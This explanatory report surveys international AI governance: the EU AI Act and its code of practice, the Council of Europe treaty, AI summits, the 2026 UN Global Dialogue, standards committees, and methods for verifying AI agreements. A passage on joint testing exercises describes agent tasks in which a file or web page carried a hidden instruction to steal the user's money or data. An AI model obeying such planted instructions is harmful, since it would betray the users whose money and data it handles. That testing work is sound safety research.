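Governments can repeat a powerful state's language without deferring to it. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The United States had proposed it and more than 100 countries co-sponsored it, according to *Statement from Vice President Harris on the UN General Assembly Resolution* (Harris, 2024). Two years later India and the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, were still using the phrase, although Washington had turned against UN governance of AI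 and they were no longer following its policy.

### Europe's fight over general-purpose models

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. Time magazine later reported that OpenAI lobbied EU officials in 2022 not to class such systems as inherently high-risk. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 did not class them that way, but OpenAI only partly succeeded, because Parliament added other duties, including one to identify and reduce a model's risks.

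In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for these models, and the talks stalled. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead, under which developers would describe their models publicly and follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The labs Mistral, in Paris, and Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, stood to benefit, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral. Supporters of the proposal argued that strict rules would stop European labs from catching up with American ones.

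No AI institute could have tested that claim, because it was a forecast about an industry. France and Germany also had strong public research centres, so ignorance does not explain their position well. They wanted successful labs of their own and probably believed what those labs told them about the cost of regulation. Parliament's negotiators had fewer specialists, and the Commission had not yet set up its AI Office, but they held out for binding rules.

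Under the agreement of 8 December 2023, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and have a copyright policy. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Open models without systemic risk are exempt from some of the paperwork. The three governments had obtained lighter duties for smaller models, but not self-regulation. The EU also set its compute threshold for systemic risk at a tenth of the one President Biden had chosen for American reporting rules that October, so it had not simply copied the American number.

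Less than three months later, Microsoft announced that it would partner with Mistral and invest €15 million in the company. Some members of the European Parliament complained that they had made concessions for a European champion that was now working with a large American company. Any information they had lacked was about Mistral's business plans rather than its models.

### A code written with the companies

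The AI Act left much of the detail to a code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. The Commission appointed independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to draft it, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. Companies objected to several of the proposed duties, and in April 2025 the US government also pressed the Commission to change its approach. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, complained that developers had their own workshops with the drafters while most other participants had far less access.

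The final code, published in July 2025, contains at least one idea that the labs had tried first. Each company has to write a safety framework that states in advance which dangerous abilities would trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI had published similar frameworks in 2023. But the independent evaluator METR had also promoted the idea, and some of the drafters could judge it, so its inclusion is only weak evidence that they deferred to the labs.

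The drafters also changed which risks companies must examine. The second draft put large-scale illegal discrimination on the compulsory list, and the third moved it to a list of risks to consider. Civil society groups protested, but the final code has only four compulsory risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. The change could be an example of the second sign, a position dropped under pressure, or it could reflect a real disagreement about whether discrimination comes mainly from a model or from the way people use it.

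The code's rules on outside testing are clearer evidence of a shortage of knowledge. The code requires independent evaluators to examine the riskiest models, but it exempts companies that search for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. That exemption would matter much less if Europe had more evaluators.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act binds all six companies whether or not they signed. The Commission's greater problem is that its small evaluation unit must then decide whether to believe the companies' own risk reports.

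### The private-sector clause

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, began negotiating a binding treaty on AI in 2022. The United States, Canada, Japan and several other countries took part as observers.

The main dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies, as the European Commission wanted. The United States wanted the obligations to apply only to public bodies unless a country chose to extend them. The news site Euractiv reported that Britain, Canada and Japan were among the countries that backed the American position. The United States had earlier persuaded the other governments to move the drafting into a closed group without civil society organisations.

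Under the final text, adopted in May 2024, every party has to apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each party also has to address the risks from other companies, either by applying the treaty's obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures", and declare which option it has chosen. A country could therefore decide that softer measures are enough for those other companies.

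The delegations did not need computer scientists to understand this clause, and better evidence about AI would not have changed what the Americans wanted. The Americans had leverage because they could stay out of the treaty, which would have meant much less without the country where most of the leading labs are based. The EU also had less to lose by compromising because its own law already covered companies.

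The United States signed in September 2024, but the president who took office four months later was far less interested in such agreements. The Europeans had permanently weakened the clause in exchange for a signature that may never lead to ratification.

### Four summits

Governments have also issued statements at a series of AI summits. None of these statements is binding.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | What it contained on risk |
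|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | A warning of serious, "even catastrophic", harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China (ministers' statement) | A promise to work on thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the United States or Britain | General principles, with no thresholds |
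| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations, including the United States and China | General principles and voluntary initiatives |

The best test of whether governments defer to labs is what followed the Seoul summit. Governments said there that they would develop proposals, in time for the Paris summit, on when a model's risks become severe. Sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for their own models. Many of the companies published something, but governments agreed on no thresholds in Paris, so the companies' were the only ones in use. Most governments lacked the staff to write their own, but Britain and the United States had enough, which suggests that politics mattered more than expertise.

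The politics had changed by then. Vice President Vance used his speech in Paris to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity", as the White House technology adviser, Kratsios (2026), put it in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. Neither the United States nor Britain endorsed the statement. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and dealt too little with national security, and denied that it was following Washington. Those objections were reasonable, since the text was vague. But Britain also wanted good trade relations with the new administration, and it took the same position as the Americans despite having one of the world's best AI institutes.

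Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The next day the United States joined the summit's declaration. It gave up little, because the text had no concrete commitments (Daily Sabah, *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps*, 2026). Critics called the text too generic to protect the public (Khaleej Times, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, 2026).

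*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) partly blames technology companies for the summits' move away from safety. India's summit recorded 600,000 participants, compared with about 100 at Bletchley, yet civil society organisations had no place in the main discussions on a day when the heads of large technology companies took part. But the paper also describes how the Indian government promoted "AI sovereignty" and a larger role for middle powers. India, like France the year before, had its own reasons to talk about growth. The move away from safety therefore reflects shared interests as well as pressure from Washington and the labs.

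### What governments wanted in Geneva

Most of the world's governments attended the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers, with delegations from 163 countries. The EU's diplomatic service counted 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries (EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026)).

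The United States took part only at a working level. Its representative, Katie Strickland of the White House science office, spoke mainly about AI adoption and economic growth. On security, she said that industry is "intimately aware" of where AI stands and where it is going, but "Government is not." She concluded that only voluntary cooperation between the two could adapt quickly enough, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

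Strickland was speaking for the government with the best access to frontier models, so this was an unusually open statement of reliance on the labs. Yet the same government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models a few weeks earlier, which shows that it trusts companies' knowledge of the technology but does not always let them decide what to do with it.

American officials oppose international control much more consistently. In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", though he saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026)). CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* explains that the administration would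 rather set standards in practice, by getting other countries to adopt American technology.

China's ambassador, Jia Guide, wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and to focus on capacity-building. He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"* (2026)). This principle would help Chinese companies sell AI products in countries the US is trying to win over. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN.

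In *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the European Union asked for a "credible, independent scientific baseline" and warned of a race to the bottom. It offered to share its experience with risk-based AI regulation and complained that political debate was moving faster than the evidence. It also admitted that "we do not know everything".

The G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue" for developing countries. The group asked for permanent capacity-building programmes, voluntary financing, technology transfer and easier access to the UN's experts. Indonesia's minister described her country's position as "capacity before compliance". Malawi's minister said poor countries face an "impossible choice" in which they must meet the same high standards as rich ones with far fewer resources, or else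 accept dangerous systems or fall behind.

Some of these countries said they lacked expertise. Lesotho's deputy prime minister told the meeting that countries without technical skills and institutions cannot regulate AI effectively or take a meaningful part in global talks (United Nations' *Setting the Scene*). Others stressed control over resources. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for training data to count as a "sovereign resource" (*SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026*, 2026).

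### Who shaped the result

The co-chairs in Geneva, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote an 18-page summary and released it on 8 September (Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026)). Governments did not negotiate a text, so two small states had more control over the wording than the United States or China.

They identified four areas of emerging agreement, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

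- AI can support development if governments weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access;
- wide gaps in computing, data and skills call for sustained investment and cooperation;
- everyone involved with AI has to consider human rights, and especially the protection of children;
- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The first two areas closely resemble the Group of 77's position. But the first also resembles AFICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), in which business groups wrote that "access to technology alone is not enough". The businesses mainly wanted favourable policies, while the developing countries wanted money and technology. Both could accept the same sentence, so we cannot tell from its wording who had more influence.

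Human rights are a better test, because governments disagreed about them. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compared the national statements and found that the Group of 77, Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay mentioned them explicitly. Uruguay had also delivered the Group of 77's statement, so it evidently wanted to go further than the group could. The co-chairs included human rights in their summary and linked them to the protection of children, a goal that was easier for everyone to support.

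The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had opened the meeting by calling for two safety measures, "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods of evaluating risks, but neither is among the four areas. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

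Lesotho and Malawi explained that they wanted the means to judge and manage AI before they took on new obligations, so the lower priority officials gave to safety doesn't necessarily mean they failed to understand the risks. The United States would still have opposed global baselines even if every delegation had brought a team of evaluators.

The ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis are due to co-chair the next session in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 (United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The co-chairs are expected to look for common understandings on priorities, so governments may have to argue over wording that the first co-chairs could choose themselves.

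### Engineers who write the standards

Much of the detail that summits and treaties leave out ends up in technical standards. A standard might define how to test a model or what a developer has to record. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirement it covers. National standards organisations usually vote on the final text, but volunteers, many of them company employees, write the drafts.

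In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a critic of corporate lobbying, published a count of the members of the joint European committee that writes standards for the AI Act. About 55% of the 143 members worked for companies or consultancies, and 9% represented civil society. A headcount does not show who won the arguments, and engineers from rival firms can catch each other's exaggerations, as they did on the ozone treaty's technology panel. But those engineers may all want tests that are cheap and easy to pass, and few ministries can spare someone to spend years in meetings arguing with them.

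States have more formal power at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency whose members are governments, though companies can take part. China has used it most effectively. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an ITU standard for comparing AI models, adopted in March 2025, that its supporters call the first of its kind. A Chinese state-backed academy is leading work to turn the standard into a testing system. Another new group, on AI in robots and other machines, also has Chinese leadership.

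Arnaud Taddei, who works for the American chip company Broadcom and chairs the ITU's group on security standards, complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. He said of his Chinese colleagues that "they have planned it, they have organized themselves". American labs may ignore an ITU test because it is voluntary. But a developing country without its own test could well adopt it, and would then rely on Chinese judgements about what to measure.

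Governments probably defer for lack of knowledge most often in these committees. The disputes are technical, the meetings attract little political attention, and a delegate who finds a flaw in a proposed test has a reasonable chance of getting the test changed. A country that sends no delegate will know little about what it has accepted.

### Governments that refused, and experts who could not help

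Governments do not always need AI experts to stand up to a lab. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. The authority did not have to evaluate the model, because it could enforce a privacy law and OpenAI wanted Italian customers.

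The EU's rules for general-purpose AI are a larger example. Labs and several governments tried to weaken them, but the main duties survived. The EU was less firm on high-risk uses of AI. In 2026 it postponed the AI Act's rules for those uses by 16 months, after American officials had warned it against further regulation. European companies were also asking for more time, and many of the technical standards were not ready, so the United States may have got what it wanted without being the main cause of the delay.

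In a simpler case, Britain briefly lost access to unreleased American models. Its government was well staffed but could do little except ask Washington to reconsider. Other countries seem to have learned from the American ban on foreign use of Anthropic's models in June. Later that month the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and seven other new partners joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Tanner and colleagues report that several participants at a closed forum in July said many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models.

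Thirty-four countries also joined the United States in a statement favouring growth in AI. Helberg had introduced the American declaration by urging governments not to approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). Some signatories surely agreed with him. But if the forum's participants were right, others had a practical reason to stay on good terms with Washington, and having more evaluators would not have removed that reason. El Salvador joined Pax Silica less than two weeks before it co-chaired the meeting in Geneva, but it still helped write a summary that favoured international cooperation.

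### Knowledge or leverage?

The Council of Europe treaty is the clearest case of governments deferring because they lacked leverage. Everyone understood the clause on private companies, but the Europeans accepted a weaker version to keep the United States involved. The Paris and New Delhi summits were similar, although several governments also had their own reasons for wanting to talk less about safety.

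In the EU's 2023 talks, France, Germany and Italy mainly defended what they saw as their industrial interests. They relied on the labs' forecasts but were not simply deferring to the labs, and Parliament resisted even though it had fewer experts. Lack of knowledge is more of a problem for the code of practice, because Europe has too few independent evaluators and the Commission has a small team to check what companies report.

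Many developing countries in Geneva said they lacked the expertise to take a full part, but they still got their main concern into the summary. Even with more expertise, they could not have obtained common safety tests that bound the United States.

Expertise therefore seems to matter most in arguments about how to measure something, and least in arguments about who the rules should bind. A ministry that can afford only two AI specialists would probably get more from sending them to a standards committee than to a summit.

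## Can experts prepare an AI agreement before governments want one?

Seismologists had a monitoring system almost ready when governments negotiated a nuclear test ban, because they had kept working on it for eighteen years. Some AI researchers hope to do something similar. By IFP's count, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development. They want governments to be able to arrange a slowdown later, but did not ask for one now. According to Fortune (2026), they warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to arrange one.

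### What would inspectors have to check?

An agreement might limit large training runs or require labs to test their models and report accidents. In a brief described in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board says outsiders should be able to confirm how a lab trained a model, what the model can do and whether the lab tested it properly.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by RAND researchers, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a country's declarations about its computing are true, including which models it trained and how they scored. They also have to check that the country has left nothing out, such as a secret data centre or undeclared work on chips in a known one.

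Omissions are much harder to rule out than false declarations, because a lab cannot show inspectors that it has no models beyond the ones it declared. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from the University of Oxford, suggests counting chips as one answer. The number of chips is finite, so the more inspectors can account for, the less computing power is left for cheating.

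The count would have to be very good, though. Suppose that a country has a million chips like those in Colossus and inspectors account for 95% of them. At 40% of their theoretical speed, the other 50,000 could perform 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European threshold, would take them:

10<sup>26</sup> / (2 × 10<sup>19</sup>) = 5 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about 58 days

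Inspectors who check test results also need to know that the model they tested is the one the lab uses, and that the lab did not see the questions in advance. Incident reports need a different kind of check, because a power meter cannot detect an accident that a lab has kept quiet about. Inspectors would probably have to hear about it from an employee or a victim.

Some researchers think an agreement would also have to restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that chip controls alone would not stop the development of better AI. To verify limits on research, inspectors would have to find out what scientists are working on, and research leaves far fewer physical traces than a data centre.

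### Inspectors now or machines later

A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), relies heavily on methods that governments could use almost immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres and use power consumption, heat and network traffic as further clues to what the chips were doing. If they still could not rule out banned training on the chips, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

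Intrusive measures need little new technology, but inspectors might see valuable secrets, and a country could lose the use of its chips for lawful work. IFP expects any reliable agreement made today to need them. A plan to slow only the most dangerous research could then turn into a general pause.

Harack and colleagues would have computers do most of the checking. Their scheme has four steps:

1. While a lab trains a model, security features in the chips or devices on the network record a short code for the data and software involved. The code reveals nothing about them, but it would no longer match if somebody changed them afterwards.
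2. The lab later sends the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and continue to guard.
3. Computers there compare the data with the codes, then test whether the lab followed the rules. The tests can stay secret too, so the lab cannot prepare for them.
4. Only the result leaves the building.

The Oxford report estimates that engineers might need as little as several months of focused work to build and install the network devices. New security features inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and customers would have to replace the old ones. The report expects governments to be able to verify rules for data centres "within a few years" if they make a serious effort. It considers the prospects much worse for AI in mobile weapons.

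Baker and colleagues describe six methods that could back each other up:

| Method | What it could reveal | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | What software and data the chips processed | Some exist, but a determined state might defeat them |
| Taps on the network | Whether traffic between chips matches the declared work | Engineers are building pilots |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs research, sensors and separate trusted computers |
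| Whistleblowers | Hidden sites and false declarations | Available now, but depends on how loyal the cheats' staff are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Available now, but people may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Undeclared data centres | In use, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

They found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, which is encouraging but far from a working system. They expect states to be able to get around the devices until research and equipment improve substantially.

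By April 2026 the technology had passed a small practical test. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes how AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined inspected the software together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without any of them revealing its data to the others. The demonstration used a type of security that Nvidia's recent chips already support. Harack thinks labs and AI institutes could use this approach widely today for commercial models. But those chips were not designed to keep out American or Chinese government hackers, and Harack expects a system robust enough for state secrets to take a few more years.

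Two companies are also building equipment. Amodo describes its pilot system in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The system reruns computing work to check that a data centre did what it declared. At Lucid Computing, a government-funded team tries to break verification devices and publishes the results, including the failures. These tests should be more informative than a demonstration in which everyone wants the system to work.

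Even by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, according to IFP. One advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions, more than CAISI's 2026 budget. IFP wants CAISI and industry to lead a consortium that would share equipment, offer prizes and build a pilot data centre. It also proposes a military research programme modelled on Project Vela, which developed ways to detect Soviet nuclear tests.

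### What the joint tests involved

Government institutes have some practice working together. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial on a single model before the network's first meeting. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented another exercise in Paris in February 2025, which examined whether test results varied by language and whether an AI model could grade the answers as well as a person. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists nine participants, including Kenya and South Korea but not the United States.

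The same nine took part in the exercise on AI agents, and the network published the results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore's institute ran two models, a large closed one and a smaller open one, on 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks were requests to commit fraud. Others were harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal the user's money or data.

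The closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the open one 23%. The best scores in the Paris exercise, which used conversations, had reached about 99%, but the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. The agents scored low partly because they had trouble working the software, which was enough to fail some harmless tasks under the scoring rules.

The closed model's score ranged from about 33% to 57% depending on the language. With 156 tasks, a score of 46% has a margin of error of about ±8 points, and each model was tested only once in each language, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Translation also caused problems. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the software the model had to use, which made the software fail.

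Each institute graded answers in one to three languages, and the human graders did not always agree on what was safe. For example, they had to decide whether a model may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some graders always chose a pass or a fail, while others more readily marked difficult cases as impossible to assess. The two AI graders' verdicts differed from the humans' on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient.

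The British, European and Australian teams ran a separate set of hacking tests on two open models, using software from CAISI for one of the two sets of tasks. They started with the same settings, then varied them one at a time. Changing the model's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference, but the choice of tasks and chance both mattered a great deal. On the easier set, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some of its ten attempts but not in others. Two institutes that tried each of those tasks only once could easily have reported opposite results.

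The testers also concluded that these models gained almost nothing from using more than a million tokens. AISI's later tests of newer models suggest that inspectors who relied on this finding would have stopped testing too soon.

The AI institutes' exercises have so far compared methods rather than tested a monitoring system. The institutes knew which models they were testing, and nobody tried to hide one. The Group of Scientific Experts, by contrast, practised on real seismic events that it could not predict, and had to work out what had happened from scattered recordings. But the seismologists also had to standardise their measurements before they could run a realistic network, and the institutes have begun standardising theirs.

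IFP's proposed contest would be a more realistic rehearsal. National institutes and companies would each run AI work on a small cluster and sign mock agreements about how to use it. They would then compete for prizes by breaking an agreement without getting caught, or by proving that another team had broken one. Like the trial inspections of chemical plants, the contest would show negotiators how a proposed rule works in practice, though unlike them it would also reward undetected cheating.

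### Talks outside government

Devices will not produce an agreement if the United States and China never discuss how to use them. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held unofficial talks on AI and national security for seven years. In such meetings, which diplomats call Track II, former officials and academics can try out ideas, and their governments can deny any connection with the results.

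R. David Edelman, one of the American participants, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the talks have survived because of mutual interest rather than mutual trust. Both sides worry that terrorists could use AI to hack computer systems or make biological weapons. Edelman was also struck to hear from Beijing that even the Chinese government could not keep up with the technology.

The official talks suggest that years of unofficial contact between experts had limited influence. The two governments met in Geneva in May 2024, about five years after the unofficial dialogue began. According to Brookings, the United States sent a team of technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Ryan Hass, another American participant in the dialogue, called the meeting "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations.

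In 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume official talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced this as a formal result of their summit, while Washington initially issued no statement. Edelman and Hass attributed the decision to the two governments' shared fears. They did not claim credit for it, and they gave no example of a government decision that their dialogue had changed. Deniability makes such influence hard to trace, so the dialogue may have helped in ways that neither government would admit.

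The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists rather than former officials. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who work in Canada, and Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, from China, were among those behind their 2024 statement from Venice. Harack and colleagues cite the statement as evidence that academics see a particular need for AI verification. This citation shows some influence on researchers but is little evidence of influence on governments.

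The American seismologists who worked near Semipalatinsk in 1986 brought back measurements as well as contacts. American and Chinese engineers could perhaps do something similar by both taking apart and testing a simple network device. IFP suggests a more modest start, using the official talks to discuss which verification technologies each government might use.

### Is AI too different from bombs and chemicals?

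Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they distinguished types of missile by measuring neutrons, and any trained expert could check the reading. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no comparable method can detect in advance the harm an AI system might do. Researchers are trying to work out what a model's internal numbers mean, but they cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

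Chips draw power and give off heat, so inspectors can measure how much computing takes place, but computing is only a rough sign of danger. A seismologist who proves that a country set off a nuclear explosion has proved that it broke the test ban, whereas an inspector who proves that a training run stayed below a limit may still know very little about what the model can do. Baker and colleagues accept this and leave open which technical rules would make people safer.

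Software is also easy to copy and move. Once someone has stolen a model's weights, inspectors cannot count the copies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that a state could split a large training run among several small, innocent-looking data centres. On this view, the better precedent is biological weapons, which are also easy to multiply and still have no inspections. The main reply is that training the most capable models still takes a great many chips, which can't be copied like files. That makes a limit on training look easier to verify than a limit on how people use a finished model.

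The speed of change is a more serious problem. Seismologists could work slowly because the rock under Kazakhstan stayed much the same. IFP estimates that the efficiency of AI training may improve tenfold or more each year. If so, the 50,000 missing chips that needed 58 days for a training run this year could train an equally capable model in about six days next year.

Countries may also keep adding chips after they agree to pause training. Gan (2026) models this case in *Agreements Have a Clock*. As the chips accumulate, a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the others less time to respond. If the country with the missing chips doubled its total and inspectors still missed 5%, the six days would become three. Gan finds that cheaper monitoring helps an agreement last longer, but the time to respond still shrinks.

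Fast change makes early preparation more valuable, because governments that wait for a crisis may have only weeks to prepare. Harack and colleagues think serious work would have to start at least a year, and perhaps a few years, before full verification. But experts would have to keep revising their plans. A compute threshold or a list of dangerous skills could be out of date before anyone signs an agreement, though a method for proving that nobody has altered a file should remain useful for a long time.

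Secrecy separates AI less clearly from the earlier cases, because Soviet weapons scientists and chemical companies also had secrets to protect. AI labs have more to fear, since inspectors may need to test a model's weights, which are also what a thief would most want to steal. However, a program could do the inspecting and its memory could then be erased, whereas no human inspector can promise to forget. Both sides would still have to trust the chips that run the program, and the known ways of checking an advanced chip's full structure destroy the chip.

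Even the cooperative tests have been fairly secretive. Seah and colleagues identify the models only by letter, so outsiders cannot repeat the exercise on the same models. Norway, by contrast, was free to share its seismic recordings with anyone.

The experts also disagree about whether there is a serious danger to control. When IFP examined the claims in the employees' letter, it found evidence that labs were automating more of their research, but thought the case for serious risks rested more on qualitative argument. However, seismologists in the Group of Scientific Experts could agree on where to put seismometers without settling whether a test ban was a good idea, even though their governments wanted very different things.

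The seismologists could do so partly because they knew they were looking for explosions, whereas AI verification engineers have no target that clear. Amodo points out that some tools can check only one kind of claim, such as whether a data centre is training models or running them, and it wants companies and governments to say which claims matter most. Governments could do that without promising to sign anything, as they did when they gave the seismologists their mandate.

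## What can a country with few AI experts do?

A government with few AI experts can use outside advice, share specialists with other governments, or hire a small team of its own. Outside advice is the cheapest option, but a ministry needs somebody who can tell good advice from bad, so most governments will need a combination of these.

### Two reports anyone can read

The UN's scientific panel offers every government free advice once a year. Its first report, in July 2026, found that most countries could not assess frontier models for themselves. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel in autumn 2025. The secretary-general recommended 40 of them for their expertise, but also considered governments' nominations and tried to balance disciplines, regions and genders. No country can have more than two members.

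The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, as Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports. Ukraine abstained, worried about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia. American officials argued that the UN had exceeded its mandate, so a small delegation that cites the panel may not persuade them.

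Panel members serve for three years and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could conflict with their work. They write an annual report for the Global Dialogue and can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. They review existing research but do not test models themselves. UN staff provide support but do not review or approve the findings. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the IPCC's climate reports line by line, which gives the summaries political weight but takes a long time. The AI panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its report less than four months later.

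The International AI Safety Report concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI, whereas the UN panel also covers jobs, health, culture and children. Governments asked for the report at the Bletchley summit in 2023, and Britain funds it. Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, leads the writing. About 100 experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025, and some 30 governments nominated people to advise them. A delegation preparing for talks on dangerous AI abilities would probably get more from the safety report, but the UN panel has a better claim to speak to every country because the General Assembly created it.

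In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) complains that such efforts have mostly proceeded in isolation, and mentions that another report, on AI safety in the global South, is coming. Finlay runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies and civil society groups. Bengio's two roles should help keep the existing reports consistent, but they also mean that a government consulting both does not get two fully independent opinions.

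Neither report can help a delegate who has until tomorrow morning to answer a proposal to raise a compute threshold. Their writers do not know what the delegate's country wants or would give up. The UN panel also may not prescribe policy, and it leaves out military AI. Every government receives the panel's findings at the same time, so the findings can narrow the gap between a small delegation and a large one but cannot give either an advantage. UN News' *‘The science is here’*, the UN's own account of the launch, says that closing the gaps the panel found requires sustained investment in governments' own capacity.

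### Why delegations trusted a model from MIT

Negotiators have sometimes borrowed a tool instead of a report. In the 1970s, governments at the Law of the Sea talks argued over metals on the deep seabed, beyond any country's waters. Some people claimed the metals were worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but nobody had mined them commercially. Delegates could not tell how much a mine would earn, or how much it could pay the rest of the world and stay in business.

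At the Law of the Sea Conference, India wanted mining companies to pay a fee, and the United States refused. The two sides agreed after reviewing a computer model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to LitCharts' *Law of the Sea Conference*, a study guide to the negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*. The model estimated what a mine would cost and earn, so delegates could see how a proposed payment would affect the mine's profits.

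An example with invented figures shows how this could change minds. Suppose that a company pays a $60 million fee five years before it sells any metal, and that its investors expect to earn 15% a year. By the time sales begin, the fee has cost the investors:

60 × 1.15<sup>5</sup> ≈ $121 million

A royalty, which is a share of sales, does less damage because the company pays it only once money is coming in. A developing country could therefore accept a lower fee in return for a royalty and raise at least as much money. The Americans could see that a profitable mine could afford to pay something.

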